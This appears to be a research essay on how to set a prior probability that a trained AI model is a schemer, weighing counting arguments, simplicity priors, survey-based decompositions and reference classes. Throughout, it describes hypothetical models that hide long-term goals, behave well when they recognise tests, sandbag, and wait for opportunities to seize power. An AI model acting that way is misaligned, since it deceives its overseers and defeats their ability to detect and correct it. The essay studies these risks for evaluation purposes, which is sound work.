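If the counting argument were the only support for scheming, Belrose and Pope could rightly say that scheming is one elaborate story among thousands and never deserved 25%. But Carlsmith points out that their essay leaves out two arguments about the path that training takes. In one, a model picks up a long-term goal along the way. In the other, making the model a schemer is the easiest improvement available to training. Matthew Barnett, in a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, agreed that both counting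 arguments are weak but thought an estimate of 0.1% was far too confident. He suggested that scheming could more plausibly arise if developers accidentally rewarded it. Belrose replied that she saw no need to address this without a concrete proposal for how it would happen.

### Counting programs instead of goals

People continued to use the counting argument after this exchange. A heading on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a reason why an AI would aim at anything other than what its developers trained it to aim at: "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay discussed whether a better count could rescue the argument.

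In 2024, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger defended a proposal to count the programs or parameter settings that would produce each kind of model. Suppose a program has 20,000 bits of space. Storing the answers to the 992 sums in the addition example takes about 14,000 bits, which leaves 6,000 free. A program that really adds might take 1,000 bits, which leaves 19,000 free. Each free bit can be 0 or 1 without changing what the program does, so adding programs outnumber memorising ones by about 2^13,000 to 1. The sizes of the program and the adder are invented, but any rule much shorter than the list of answers gives a similar result. Counting programs therefore predicts that networks will generalise, so the overfitting parallel doesn't refute this way of counting.

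Steven Byrnes applies this to goals in a later comment. A program that takes its goal from whatever happens to be in memory is shorter than one with the goal of helpfulness, because it doesn't have to use any bits to specify helpfulness, and so more versions of it exist. This reasoning assumes that the program has a slot for its goal, which Belrose and Pope say training is unlikely to produce.

Byrnes also limits the argument to models capable of long-term deception. He accepts that deception takes extra computation, since the model must track both the truth and its cover story, and that this is some evidence against deception. He agrees that if other reasons rule out scheming by a particular kind of model, counting provides negligible evidence of danger.

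Another commenter questions what counting the possibilities adds if we have to weight them anyway. He gives the example of a biased coin that comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is close to 60%.

### Weighting each goal by how easily training reaches it

The commenter's question has a simple mathematical answer. Let n be the number of goals in a class and w the average probability that training ends at any one of them, with S for schemers and N for non-schemers. Then

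P(S) / P(N) = ( n_S × w_S ) / ( n_N × w_N )

Suppose 1,000 schemer-like goals and 10 others would produce the same score. If training is equally likely to produce each goal, scheming is 100 times as likely as not. The table shows the probability of scheming if training reaches the average non-schemer goal more easily than the average schemer-like one.

| How many times as easily training reaches the average non-schemer goal | Probability of scheming |
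|---|---|
| 1 (the strict argument) | 99% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 300 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% |

The table includes both Carlsmith's 25% and Belrose and Pope's 0.1%, although neither side calculated its figure this way. With these counts, the two sides disagree by a factor of more than 300 about how easily training reaches each kind of goal, and counting more goals won't settle that disagreement.

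The number of schemer-like goals depends on how finely the evaluator divides them. Splitting every schemer-like goal in two, for example by dividing "paperclips" into steel and plastic ones, would double n_S and halve w_S, because each new goal would get half the probability of the old one. The product wouldn't change, because it's the total probability that training ends at some schemer-like goal. The strict argument mistakenly changes n_S while leaving w_S alone.

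A large number of goals can still matter if their weights vary widely. Carlsmith illustrates this with restaurants, since a cuisine with more of them has more chances to include an exceptionally good one. In the row where training reaches non-schemer goals 1,000 times as easily, the probability of scheming is 9%. If one of the 1,000 schemer-like goals were 10,000 times as easy to reach as the other 999, that probability would rise to 52%. One of the arguments about the path of training uses this reasoning. It suggests that schemer-like goals are so common that one of them probably lies close to wherever the model is when it first understands its situation. But Carlsmith notes that early training has probably already moved the model close to the intended goal, because the model had to score well before it could scheme.

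The hazy argument is therefore a reason to consider scheming and to look for schemer-like goals that training would reach easily, but it doesn't justify any particular probability. An evaluator who cites it to support a figure such as 25% should say what ratio of weights she is assuming, and why.

#### Measuring the weights

Researchers can measure such weights directly when different goals lead to visibly different behaviour. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues described an agent trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went right. They fixed this by placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of training episodes. The commenter who asked what counting adds points out that an enormous number of strange policies would also have fitted the new training data, and the agent learned none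 of them.

To turn this into a weight, researchers could train 200 agents with different random seeds and then move the coin. If 190 of them went right and 10 went for the coin, training would favour going right by about 19 to 1. They could repeat this with larger models and longer tasks to see how the ratio changes. But this method wouldn't work on a schemer that recognises tests, since it would behave as the researchers wanted. They would have to measure how often weaker models acquire unintended long-term goals, and then assume something about how that rate carries over to models that can hide such goals.

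Researchers could also measure how much scheming lowers a model's performance. They could train some models to reason as a schemer would, leave otherwise similar models alone, and compare their scores when both have little time to think. If the schemers scored lower, further training would put pressure on them to change, and researchers could estimate how many steps the change would take. That estimate would replace the guess in Carlsmith's example that each step halves the space of goals. Researchers would still need to look inside the models, because further training might instead make them quicker at hiding their scheming.

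A more general source of weights is the network's random starting state. Carlsmith discusses work by Mingard and colleagues that treats training roughly as a random draw from the parameter settings that fit the data. On that view, a function's weight is the share of random starting settings that already compute it. In small networks, researchers can estimate these shares by sampling many random settings and recording which function each one computes. Nobody can do this for a goal such as helpfulness in a large language model. But Mingard's results suggest that simpler functions get larger shares, so an evaluator might try to estimate a goal's weight from its simplicity.

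## Weighting hypotheses by simplicity

Occam's razor is the rule that we should prefer the simpler of two hypotheses, other things being equal. It is easy to confuse with the claim that training neural networks tends to produce simple models, but experiments can check that claim. Occam's razor is broader because it is meant to give a prior for any hypothesis, including one that no available evidence bears on.

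### Programs as hypotheses

Weighting hypotheses by simplicity requires a way to measure it. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed treating each hypothesis as a computer program that outputs the data the hypothesis predicts. The program's length in bits measures the hypothesis's complexity. A simplicity prior based on this measure gives a program of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. A hypothesis that takes 10 more bits to state than its rival starts with about 1/1,000 of the rival's weight.

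These weights are the probabilities of writing each program by accident. If we feed a computer the results of coin flips, the chance that the first ℓ flips spell out a particular program is 2^(−ℓ). Many programs can produce the same data, so Solomonoff added up their weights. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) writes the prior for a string of data x as

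M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

The probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x followed by 1) / M(x). This averages the predictions of every program that fits the data so far, giving shorter programs more weight.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the example of a string of ten zeros. One program prints zeros for ever, another prints ten zeros followed by ones, and both fit the data. In an ordinary programming language such as Python, the second program is longer, so the prior favours another zero.

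An aligned model that passes every test is like the program that prints only zeros, and a schemer is like the program that switches. For a model that switches after exactly 1,000 tests, stating the number would take about 10 bits. But a real schemer would wait for a good opportunity instead of counting tests, and the description of that condition is no longer after a thousand tests than after ten. If the condition takes 8 bits and the descriptions are otherwise the same, the odds against scheming start at 256 to 1, and passing more tests doesn't change them.

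### Changing the language

The figure of 8 bits depends on the language. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone has already observed them and blue otherwise. In a language that has "grue" as a basic word and lacks "green", "all emeralds are green" takes longer to state than "all emeralds are grue". Similarly, Neth points out that some programming languages make ten zeros followed by ones simpler than zeros forever.

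The invariance theorem limits how much the language can matter. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program for x in language U. If U and V are both universal, meaning that each can run any program, there is a constant c such that

| K_U(x) − K_V(x) | ≤ c for every x

The proof uses an interpreter for V written in the language U. Any V program will run in U with the interpreter placed in front of it, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the interpreter's length. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter, which doesn't depend on x.

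Suppose a high-risk family of models gives an AI catastrophe a probability of 80%, and a low-risk family gives it 2%. Language U describes the high-risk family in 5 fewer bits than the low-risk one. Since 2^5 = 32, the odds are 32 to 1 and the overall probability of catastrophe is

(32/33) × 80% + (1/33) × 2% ≈ 78%

In language V, the low-risk family's description is 5 bits shorter than the high-risk family's, which reverses the weights and gives a risk estimate of about 4%. The table shows how the estimate changes if evidence then favours the high-risk family.

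| Evidence for the high-risk family | Likelihood ratio | Catastrophe, using U | Catastrophe, using V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 78% | 4% |
| 5 bits | 32 | 80% | 41% |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 80% | 78% |
| 15 bits | 32,768 | 80% | 80% |

Fifteen independent findings, each twice as likely under the high-risk family, would make the choice of language irrelevant. Findings that were equally likely under both families would leave the estimates at 78% and 4%, however many there were. The five-bit difference is also small compared with what the theorem allows, since an interpreter can easily take thousands of bits.

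Defenders of Solomonoff's prior usually stress its long-run behavior. Neth explains that any two versions will almost surely converge as data accumulate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the number of wrong predictions is limited on any sequence a program can generate, and that switching to another programming language changes this number only by a constant.

Neither result limits when the errors happen. Someone who forecasts the weather every day can tolerate a few extra mistakes at the start, but someone deciding whether to trust a model that may be waiting for an opportunity needs to avoid one particular mistake, and the constant is more than large enough to allow it.

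### Looking for a privileged language

We could rule out strange languages by requiring a language to have a short interpreter in some reference language. However, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* observes that we would then have to choose the reference language.

We could instead average over all the languages. Young (2026) studies this option in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, using a hyperprior, which is a probability distribution over priors. He proves that averaging over all universal machines produces another Solomonoff prior, as long as the weights are positive and a program can approximate them from below. The evaluator therefore has to choose weights instead of a language, and that choice determines her prior in the same way.

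*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes the more practical suggestion of putting everything we already know, up to the whole of science, before the new data. The choice of language affects predictions mainly when the data are short, and this would make them very long. In the catastrophe example, it would help if existing knowledge favours one family over the other. If both families fit that knowledge equally well and their descriptions still differ by the same 5 bits, the added data would leave their relative weights unchanged.

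No program can calculate Solomonoff's prior, so people can only approximate it, for example by searching for short programs for a limited time. Neth argues that these approximations lose the guarantee of convergence. His argument uses a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any prior that a program can calculate, the construction builds a sequence one bit at a time, always choosing the bit to which the prior gives the lower probability. A program can generate this sequence, but the prior never predicts it better than chance and gives the infinite sequence a probability of zero. Two approximations may give zero probability to different sequences, and people who use them need not converge. The same evidence can even drive them towards complete disagreement.

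### Two frameworks for catastrophe

The February 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* applies these ideas to AI risk. It calls a probability canonical if, given the available evidence, it is stable across reasonable scientific frameworks. The chance of a large asteroid hitting Earth is canonical even without a recent impact, because routine measurements of orbits bear directly on it. The essay argues that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not canonical.

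The author's main example is a disagreement between Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom compared building advanced AI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Yudkowsky replied with a parable that likens AI to an incoming asteroid and people who hope it will make them immortal to a cult. The author treats the two frameworks as programming languages, each of which makes different futures easy to describe, and argues that the history of AI so far fits both.

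The central theorem is a general form of the example with U and V. Suppose each language favours its own family of models by at least a bits, and the evidence can move the odds between the families by at most s bits, where s is smaller than a. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of catastrophe under the high-risk and low-risk families, the two overall estimates differ by at least

(p₁ − p₂) × (2^(a−s) − 1) / (2^(a−s) + 1)

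minus a small allowance for models outside both families. With 80%, 2%, a = 5 and no useful evidence, the gap is 73 percentage points. With up to 3 bits of evidence it is still at least 47.

The proof is sound if the two assumptions hold, but the essay gives little reason to believe that the frameworks favour opposite families by several bits. Nobody has written either framework out as a programming language and counted the bits. The invariance theorem doesn't show that the difference is that large, because it only sets a maximum on it. Two languages could need a thousand-bit interpreter to translate between them and still agree closely about these odds. The author says that Bostrom and Yudkowsky are only illustrations, and that Bostrom considers probabilities of catastrophe from 1% to 99% without defending any one of them.

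#### Opposite updates on the same event

The author also argues that new evidence may widen the disagreement between the two sides. Suppose a company's new model finds many unknown software vulnerabilities. Someone who thinks like Yudkowsky might raise their estimate of the risk, concluding that capabilities are growing faster than control, while someone who thinks like Bostrom might lower theirs, expecting the warning to prompt governments to act.

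Two people who use different languages can update in opposite directions on the same event when they compare broad families of hypotheses, because they may disagree about which members of a family are most likely. They can't do so with two fully specified hypotheses, because each gives the event a definite probability and the likelihood ratio is therefore the same in every language. Here is an example of opposite updates, with invented numbers.

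| Hypothesis | Chance of the discovery | Prior in the alignment framework | Prior in the surgery framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe after visible warnings | 80% | 45% | 5% |
| Catastrophe without visible warnings | 20% | 5% | 45% |
| Safety because warnings prompt regulation | 80% | 5% | 45% |
| Safety because progress stalls | 20% | 45% | 5% |

Both sides start with a 50% probability of catastrophe and agree on how likely the discovery is under each hypothesis. After the discovery, the probability of catastrophe rises to 74% in the alignment framework and falls to 26% in the surgery framework. If similar discoveries keep coming, these figures level off near 90% and 10%, because by then only two hypotheses matter and they predict the discoveries equally well.

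The essay instead models the disagreement as a random walk, in which some observations widen the gap and others narrow it. Suppose the gap starts at 10 bits and each observation moves it by one bit. If 40% of observations widen the gap, it closes after 50 observations on average. If 49% widen it, closing takes 500 on average. If 60% widen it, there is a 98% chance that the gap never closes. The essay doesn't show that real disagreements about AI follow such a walk, and the share of observations that widen the gap is unknown.

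#### Permanent loss

Some writers define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The essay also argues that, under this definition, any program that estimates the probability of catastrophe by simulating futures will mislabel some of them. The program has to stop at some point and label each future as a catastrophe or not, but a future that looks hopeless by then might still include a recovery.

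An evaluator can avoid this problem by adding a deadline to the hypothesis, as in "most people will die before 2100". Whether a model is scheming today doesn't depend on the infinite future, so hypotheses about that don't need a deadline.

| Step in the essay | Status |
|---|---|
| Changing language moves the odds between two models by at most the translation cost | Proved |
| The evidence so far hardly separates the high-risk and low-risk families | Assumed |
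| Different frameworks make opposite families simple | Assumed |
| Given both assumptions, overall estimates can differ by nearly the full distance between the families | Proved |
| Disagreement follows a random walk | Assumed |
| A program that labels futures will mislabel some of them | Proved for events that depend only on the infinite future |
| The best such programs of limited length in two very different languages will disagree | Conjectured; the author tried and failed to prove it |

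#### Does ordinary knowledge already settle it?

One reader objected in the comments that the essay underestimates what we already know. Intelligent aliens whose planet had never been hit by a meteor could still use physics to work out what would happen if one the size of the Moon approached. The reader thinks facts about algorithms, economics and geopolitics likewise contain more than enough information for an ideal reasoner to overwhelm any prior about AI catastrophe. People who argue about AI catastrophe appeal to models of how the world works, and others can check the consequences of those models.

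The author replied that the aliens agree about the mechanism, whereas people disagree about the mechanism in the case of AI. When two rival models predict everything observed so far equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Unlimited computing power would let a reasoner calculate her prior perfectly, but it wouldn't give her evidence to distinguish the models.

This reply leaves out the extra bits a model may need to fit the facts. Suppose the high-risk model needs 12 bits of exceptions to fit what we know about how networks learn. It then predicts the known facts as well as its rival does, but its weight has fallen by a factor of 4,096. The facts have therefore counted against it, even though the final likelihood ratio is 1. The exceptions might take fewer bits in another language, but anyone relying on that possibility would have to demonstrate it.

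The reader's objection is strongest for AI catastrophe as a whole, which depends on many things that people can study now. It is weaker for the hypothesis that a particular model that recognises tests has a hidden goal, because such facts are only indirect evidence about that model, through what they show about how often training produces models of this kind.

#### Agreeing on precursors

As a remedy, the author proposes that the two sides agree in advance on an observable event that would have to come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources by itself. Both sides also have to agree, before anyone checks whether it has happened, which way the event would move their estimates.

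Agreeing on the direction prevents opposite updates, but to know how far to move, the sides also need to agree on how likely the event is under each family. Suppose they agree that it has a 60% chance of happening within five years under the high-risk family and a 5% chance under the low-risk one. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 12 to 1, and the estimates of 78% and 4% become 80% and 23%. If it doesn't, they become 75% and 3%. One precursor would therefore leave most of the disagreement in place, but several independent ones could remove it.

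This precursor would be a poor choice for scheming, because a patient schemer would avoid anything so conspicuous. The two sides could instead agree on how to interpret an experiment with models too weak to hide their goals.

### Separating what an agent wants from how well it pursues it

Even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour may not reveal its goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and wants to know what she prefers. The paper describes the person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all of her biases and mistakes. Her behaviour, or policy, is π = p(R).

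For any reward function, some planner would produce the observed policy. Someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win and be bad at it, or want to lose and be good at it. Watching more games won't show which is true, because the observer already knows the whole policy.

We might expect simplicity to rule out the sillier explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that three of them are about as simple as any explanation can be:

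- The person has no preferences, and her planner produces π regardless of the reward.
- She is perfectly rational, and her only preference is to do exactly what she does.
- She is perfectly irrational, and always does what she least prefers.

Any explanation that fits her behaviour lets us calculate π by running p on R. Once we have π, each of the three explanations takes only a few more bits to write down, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest explanation that fits. Similarly, if p and R explain her behaviour, −p and −R explain it equally well. In this reversed explanation, she wants the opposite of what we thought and gets everything backwards. Writing it down takes only two extra minus signs.

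The proofs assume a "reasonable" language, in which these changes add at most a small constant number of bits. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is much longer than the silly ones. To explain a person's biases properly, it would have to include details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine. If the conjecture is true, a simplicity prior favours the wrong explanations.

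An opponent could reply that the shortest description of someone's policy may already contain her real preferences and biases, so the silly explanations would be slightly longer than the true one. Even a small difference in length can matter a lot. If reversing both signs adds 8 bits, the simplicity prior favours the ordinary explanation by 256 to 1. But another reasonable description language might reduce the difference to 1 bit, or favour the reversed explanation. The result therefore still allows simplicity to favour one explanation over the other, but a modest change of language could remove that preference.

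The mathematics does not require the agent to be human. An AI model that does badly on a test might be trying and failing, or it might be doing badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. An evaluator of AI has some advantages over the observer in the paper. She can examine the model's internal workings, which might show where its aims are stored, if they are stored anywhere. And if she knew its whole policy, she would know whether it would ever try to seize power, which matters more for safety than describing its motives correctly.

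Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who judge each other's motives must share assumptions about which preferences are likely and which mistakes are normal. Those assumptions may not be justified for an AI model.

### Simplicity in trained networks

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what justifies Occam's razor. Daniel Herrmann argued that one branch of learning theory supports a preference for complex hypotheses just as well as a preference for simple ones. Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (2025) that he left out essential parts of the theory. However, they defend algorithms that favour simplicity as a pragmatic basis for practical methods, which gives only modest support for using simplicity to weight hypotheses that no data can check.

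An evaluator can use the other kind of simplicity without settling this question. Scheming is a possible result of training, so her prior on it should depend on what training tends to produce. Papers such as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) study whether networks have a built-in bias towards simple functions, and a very small network shows how such a bias can arise.

An example is a single artificial neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1 or 1, there are eight possible settings. Three of them always output 0, and one always outputs 1. The other four each compute a different function, such as outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1. No setting computes any of the other ten of the sixteen possible functions of two inputs.

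A random setting therefore has a 3/8 chance of always outputting 0 and a 1/8 chance of computing "both inputs are 1". Taking −log₂ of these probabilities gives description lengths of 1.4 bits and 3 bits. In effect, the network's design is the description language. Two people who disagree about whether green is simpler than grue can still count this neuron's settings and get the same answer.

For a large model, the evaluator would need to know which goals are simple in this sense and how strongly training favours them. Carlsmith considers whether training might favour schemers because so many goals lead to scheming that some are bound to be simple. He accepts that this is probably true in some sense but gives the argument little independent weight. A capable model will need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward whether or not it is a schemer. A schemer can therefore be simpler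 only in how it specifies which concept to pursue.

If a model has a million concepts, a label that picks out one of them needs about 20 bits, so an unusually short label could shorten a goal's description by at most about 20 bits. Under Solomonoff's prior, a 20-bit difference would favour the simpler goal by about a million to one. But Solomonoff's rule that each bit halves the probability is a convention, and training needn't follow it. If each extra bit made a goal only 10% less likely, 20 bits would favour the simpler goal by about 8 to 1. If each made it 1% less likely, the ratio would be about 1.2 to 1.

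Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning substantially outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal. He also thinks developers could increase that disadvantage by putting models under more time pressure or making real opportunities harder to tell from traps.

The strength of the preference for simplicity and the size of the penalty for extra reasoning can both be measured in principle. Until researchers measure both in models that pursue goals, an evaluator can't tell from simplicity alone whether to raise or lower her probability of scheming. Showing that language models approximate Solomonoff's method, as the title of *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* suggests they do, wouldn't be enough, because that describes how they predict text, and a model can predict text in the same way whatever goals it later acquires.

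## Building a prior from mechanisms, comparable cases and expert judgement

An evaluator who can't get a usable prior from a formal rule can still build one from what people know about AI. She could work out the steps by which a model would become a schemer, look up how often similar things have happened, or ask people who have studied the question. She still has to choose the inputs, but they are easier to argue about than the choice of a programming language, because people can say what would make each one higher or lower.

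### Splitting scheming into conditions

Carlsmith describes what a model needs before it can scheme. It has to understand that it is a model in training and know roughly what training rewards. It needs a goal that reaches beyond the training episode, the period over which training pushes it to do well. It also has to conclude that scoring well now will help it, or other AIs, gain power that serves this goal. If we call these conditions U, G and I, then

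P(scheming) = P(U) × P(G | U) × P(I | U and G)

The table shows how three evaluators might fill this in.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| U: understands its situation | 65% | 80% | 95% |
| G: has a goal beyond the episode, given U | 25% | 40% | 65% |
| I: finds good behaviour useful for that goal, given U and G | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Scheming | 4.9% | 16% | 49% |

None of the nine inputs would seem extreme in a discussion, but the highest result is ten times the lowest. Two people can reach results that differ tenfold by differing only about 2.2-fold on each of the three factors.

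The split is still useful because it shows which part of the estimate a piece of evidence affects. For example, current models can often tell tests from real use, so the middle evaluator might raise U from 80% to nearly 100%. That would raise her estimate from 16% to almost 20%. Any further increase would have to come from G or I, and clean tests provide little evidence about either.

She has arguments on both sides of G. Carlsmith suggests that goals may have no time limit unless training adds one, and that developers will want models that can plan over long periods. But training penalises a long-term goal whenever it leads the model to give up reward now for something later. Developers could strengthen this effect by looking for such goals before the model understands its situation well enough to hide them.

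#### Treating the steps as unrelated

Each probability after the first has to assume that the earlier conditions hold, which is easy to forget. The blogger titotal gives an example in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. In 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would need to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and estimated his overall chance at 2%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later acknowledged that his estimate had been far too low. He probably should have given Trump higher chances at the later stages, because a candidate who survives the first few has shown that he is stronger than expected.

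The same thing can happen with scheming. Suppose that a developer's training process is equally likely to be one of two kinds. In the first, each of the three conditions has a 90% chance of holding, and in the second, each has a 10% chance. An evaluator who doesn't know which kind it is would give each condition 50%, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. The correct probability that all three hold is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5%.

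She would get the correct figure by conditioning each step on the earlier ones. If U holds, the process is probably of the first kind, so the probability of G rises to 82%. If G also holds, the probability of I rises to 89%. The probability of all three is therefore 50% × 82% × 89%, or about 36.5%.

#### Missing a route

The product also covers only the routes to scheming that the evaluator considered when choosing the inputs. Carlsmith describes three. A long-term goal might arise by itself before the model understands its situation, it might do so afterwards, or training might give the model such a goal because becoming a schemer improves its score.

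Suppose the evaluator estimated G by asking how often long-term goals arise by themselves, and got 16% overall. If the third route produces a schemer in 10% of the remaining cases, the total should be 16% + 84% × 10%, or about 24%. Leaving out a route biases the estimate downwards, because including another way for something to happen can't make it less likely.

The weight the third route deserves is disputed. Each small step of training has to improve the score, but a model halfway to being a schemer may not score any better than before. Carlsmith considers this a serious objection but isn't confident that it rules the route out.

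An evaluator can also bias the result downwards by adding steps that nearly follow from the earlier ones. If she adds five such steps and gives each a probability of 90% because she is reluctant to say 100%, she cuts her estimate by 41%.

### Giving the inputs distributions

If an evaluator isn't sure whether an input is 20% or 60%, she can use a distribution instead of a single number. Bates did this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest on AI forecasting, and estimated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI. The estimate assumes that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most mental work.

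Bates adapted a six-step model from a report by Carlsmith and asked people interested in AI risk to estimate each step. Of the 42 respondents, 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert.

| Step, given the ones before it | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% |
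| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity for good | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| Product | 18.7% |

When Bates asked for the overall risk directly, the average answer was 23.2%, so people's answers to the separate steps roughly matched their overall views.

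Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a random respondent's answer for each step and multiplied the six answers together. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, while about one in 20 were 50% or higher. The results are lopsided because one low answer makes the product small, and a high answer at another step can't make up for it. If four steps each have a probability of 60%, a fifth has 10% and the sixth has 100%, the product is still only 1.3%.

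The 1.6% figure is the geometric mean of the simulated risks, which is the 5,000th root of the product of all 5,000. Their ordinary mean was still around 15%, as we should expect. When the inputs are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, so adding uncertainty around those means can't turn a risk of 18.7% into one of 1.6%.

The arithmetic mean is the right one for estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose that half of all possible worlds have a risk of 50% and the other half have a risk of 0.05%. A person who doesn't know which kind she lives in faces a risk of about 25%. The geometric mean of the two risks is only 1.6%, and an insurer who used it to set premiums would charge too little to cover its losses. A single simulated risk of zero would also make the geometric mean zero, though Bates avoided this by replacing any answer of 0% with 1%.

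Bates says the most important result is the spread of risks, and that the method is fragile if the inputs are correlated. Picking each answer from a random respondent breaks up any pattern in which the same people give high answers throughout. In the example with two kinds of training process, the average risk is 36.5% if each set of answers is kept together and 12.5% if the answers are shuffled. The geometric mean is 2.7% either way, so it does not reveal this error.

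The distributions are more useful for deciding what to study. If half the plausible inputs imply a very low risk and a few imply a very high one, it is more useful to find out which are right than to refine the average. Among the worlds with an out-of-control AI in Bates's survey, the step that best separated safe worlds from dangerous ones was whether the AI could disempower humanity. The self-described experts put the probability of that step at 75.9%, compared with 57.0% for all respondents, but agreed fairly closely with everyone else on the other steps. However, these "worlds" are combinations of survey answers, so the spread measures disagreement among 42 people, and the truth could lie outside it.

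### Comparable cases

The second method is to find a group of similar cases, called a reference class, and use the share in which the event happened as the prior. Insurers do this when they price a new driver's policy from the accident records of other drivers.

Choosing a comparison class is difficult because every case belongs to many classes with different rates. A driver might be 19 years old, live in a village, own a fast car and have a degree in nursing. Including more of these facts makes the drivers in the class more similar to her but leaves fewer of them, until she is the only one. With records of millions of drivers, statistics can help identify which facts matter. An AI model that might be scheming is a computer program, a trained neural network, and an agent whose overseers reward it for seeming trustworthy, and nobody has comparable records for any of these classes.

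A large amount of data doesn't help much if the cases are too different from the one in question. titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the number of deaths followed a clear statistical pattern. Extending the pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the pattern would have to continue for seven orders of magnitude beyond the data. If the pattern curved down very slightly, the estimate would be at least 1,000 times lower.

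#### Using several classes at once

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to forecast when someone would develop AGI, using several reference classes rather than just one. He defined AGI as a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

In its simplest form, his model treats each year of AI research as a trial that either produces AGI or fails. The chance of success is the same every year but unknown. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts from a uniform prior over that chance, gives a 50% probability of success in the very first year. It would also have given a 98.5% probability of AGI within the first 65 years. These are absurd things to have believed when the field began, so Davidson replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability based on other ambitious projects. If this probability is p₁, then after n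 failed years the probability of success in the next year is

1 / ( 1/p₁ + n/v )

where v, the number of "virtual successes", controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule is the case where p₁ is 1/2 and v is 1. The table keeps v at 1 and counts 65 failed years, from 1956 to 2020.

| First-trial probability | Probability of AGI in 2021 | Probability of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
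| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 1.5% |

Sixty-five failures correct most of Laplace's initial mistake but hardly change the forecast of someone who started at 1/1,000. In the last three rows, the forecast depends mainly on the reference class used to choose p₁. Issawiki's *Reference class forecasting on human achievements argument for AI timelines* lists classes that people use for such forecasts, including ambitious technologies in science and engineering, and notable mathematical conjectures. Davidson's full analysis also considers other ways of defining a trial. He settled on about 8% for AGI by 2036, and other plausible choices gave between 1% and 18%. He made this forecast in 2021, and much more direct evidence about AI progress has appeared since then, so his method is more useful here than his number.

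A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer that the research organisation Epoch AI published in 2022, called the framework useless because there was no clear "first trial" to assign a probability to. Another reader replied that Davidson had relaxed this assumption in extensions of the model and found that it made little difference. That reader agreed that the first-trial probability, and the classes behind it, largely determine the result. Davidson's range shows how much they matter, whereas a forecaster who used only one class would have reported one number from the table and given no sign of the others.

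#### Classes for hidden goals

To use this approach for scheming, the evaluator could treat each past model as a trial, but she would need to know which of them were schemers. She would record a successful schemer as a non-schemer, so the recorded rate could be close to zero whatever the true rate was. Davidson didn't have this problem, because everyone could see that nobody had built AGI by 2020.

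She therefore needs classes in which people eventually learn the truth.

| Class | What someone could count | Why the rate may not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models trained in a similar way | How many acquired a long-term goal that nobody intended | They may not understand their situation well enough to scheme |
| Models in tests that tempt them to act covertly | The share of tests in which they did | It counts actions, and a model may recognise the test |
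| People who passed vetting for a position of trust | How many turned out to be working for someone else | People have different motives, and some are never caught |

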